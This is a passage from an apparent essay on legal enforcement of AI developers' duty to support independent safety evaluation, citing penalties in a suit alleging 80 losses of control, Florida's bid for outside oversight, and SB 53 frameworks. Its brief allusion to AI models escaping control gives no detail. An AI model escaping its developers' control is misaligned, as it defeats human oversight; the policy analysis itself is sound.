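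Civil penalties under the Unfair Competition Law are at most $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, OpenAI would owe no more than $200,000. But the complaint also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, and California courts have sometimes counted each person who received a misleading statement, which could produce a very large sum. OpenAI's spokesperson told Boone that the suit singled out one company over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. That is a fair point about enforcement that depends on an official's choice of target, but it isn't a defence to the accusation.

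Florida has come closest to asking a court to enforce independent evaluation. It sued OpenAI in June over the safety of ChatGPT, and in September it asked the judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. Bot Mutiny reports that the motion was still pending in mid-November. OpenAI said it had paused training of its most capable models after Florida's filing and would not resume until it had more safeguards. If so, the suit may have changed OpenAI's behavior without a ruling. But the order Florida wants would bind only OpenAI, so its rivals could carry on as before.

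### Leaving a choice to the developer

Someone could accept all of this and still doubt that the state can enforce an imperfect duty. Taxes and traffic lights leave people almost no choice about what to do. If a developer has a duty to support evaluation in its own way, an official who can punish it for choosing badly has taken over the choice and is enforcing a different duty.

This is a good objection to some rules. Suppose an attorney general could fine any developer whose support for evaluation was "inadequate". No developer would know in advance what counted as adequate, so a cautious one would ask the attorney general's office and do whatever it said. The developer would lose its discretion to the attorney general, and a court would struggle to decide whether it had breached the duty.

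The law can avoid this by penalising only a failure to reach a stated minimum. English parents must see that their children get a suitable education, but may send them to a state school, pay for a private one or teach them at home. The authorities can act if a child gets no suitable education, without deciding which of the three would have been best. A duty to provide money, access or computing power by 31 December would work the same way.

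The minimum that the law requires can be lower than the minimum that morality requires. This answers a possible objection, following Schroeder, that a duty with a minimum is simply a duty to give that minimum, so nothing further is left to the developer's choice. A legislature might set a minimum of 5 units because nobody could reasonably dispute it, even though a wealthy developer morally ought to give at least 10. The law would then compel the first 5. The company would still have a moral duty to give the rest, but it could choose how, and it would face only criticism if it gave nothing more. Companies may treat 5 as the proper amount once it is in law, so a legislature that sets a low minimum should say that it is only a minimum.

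Under SB 53, large developers write their own safety frameworks, and the attorney general can seek a penalty if they don't follow them. *Trust but Verify* supports this approach because the companies have much of the relevant expertise and government bodies can check their claims. Singhal (2026), in *The Conscience Fallacy*, objects that such laws enforce limits developers set for themselves, and so let the companies being regulated decide which risks are tolerable.

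Singhal's objection is strongest where a framework can be vague. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe its approach to outside assessment, but does not require any outside assessment. A company risks a penalty if it promises to have outsiders test every major model and then skips one, but it can almost never break a promise to "consider" outside testing. The careful company therefore takes on more legal risk than the careless one, a problem the law of deception also creates. A common minimum would reduce this problem, because a company could no longer lower its legal risk by promising almost nothing.

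Legislators could write such a minimum now for evaluations of a company's own models and for a defined list of incidents it must publish. A common fund would take more work. If an attorney general sued developer F today for withholding its 10 units, F's lawyers would first ask why it owed 10, and no law or agreement yet provides a basis for that figure.
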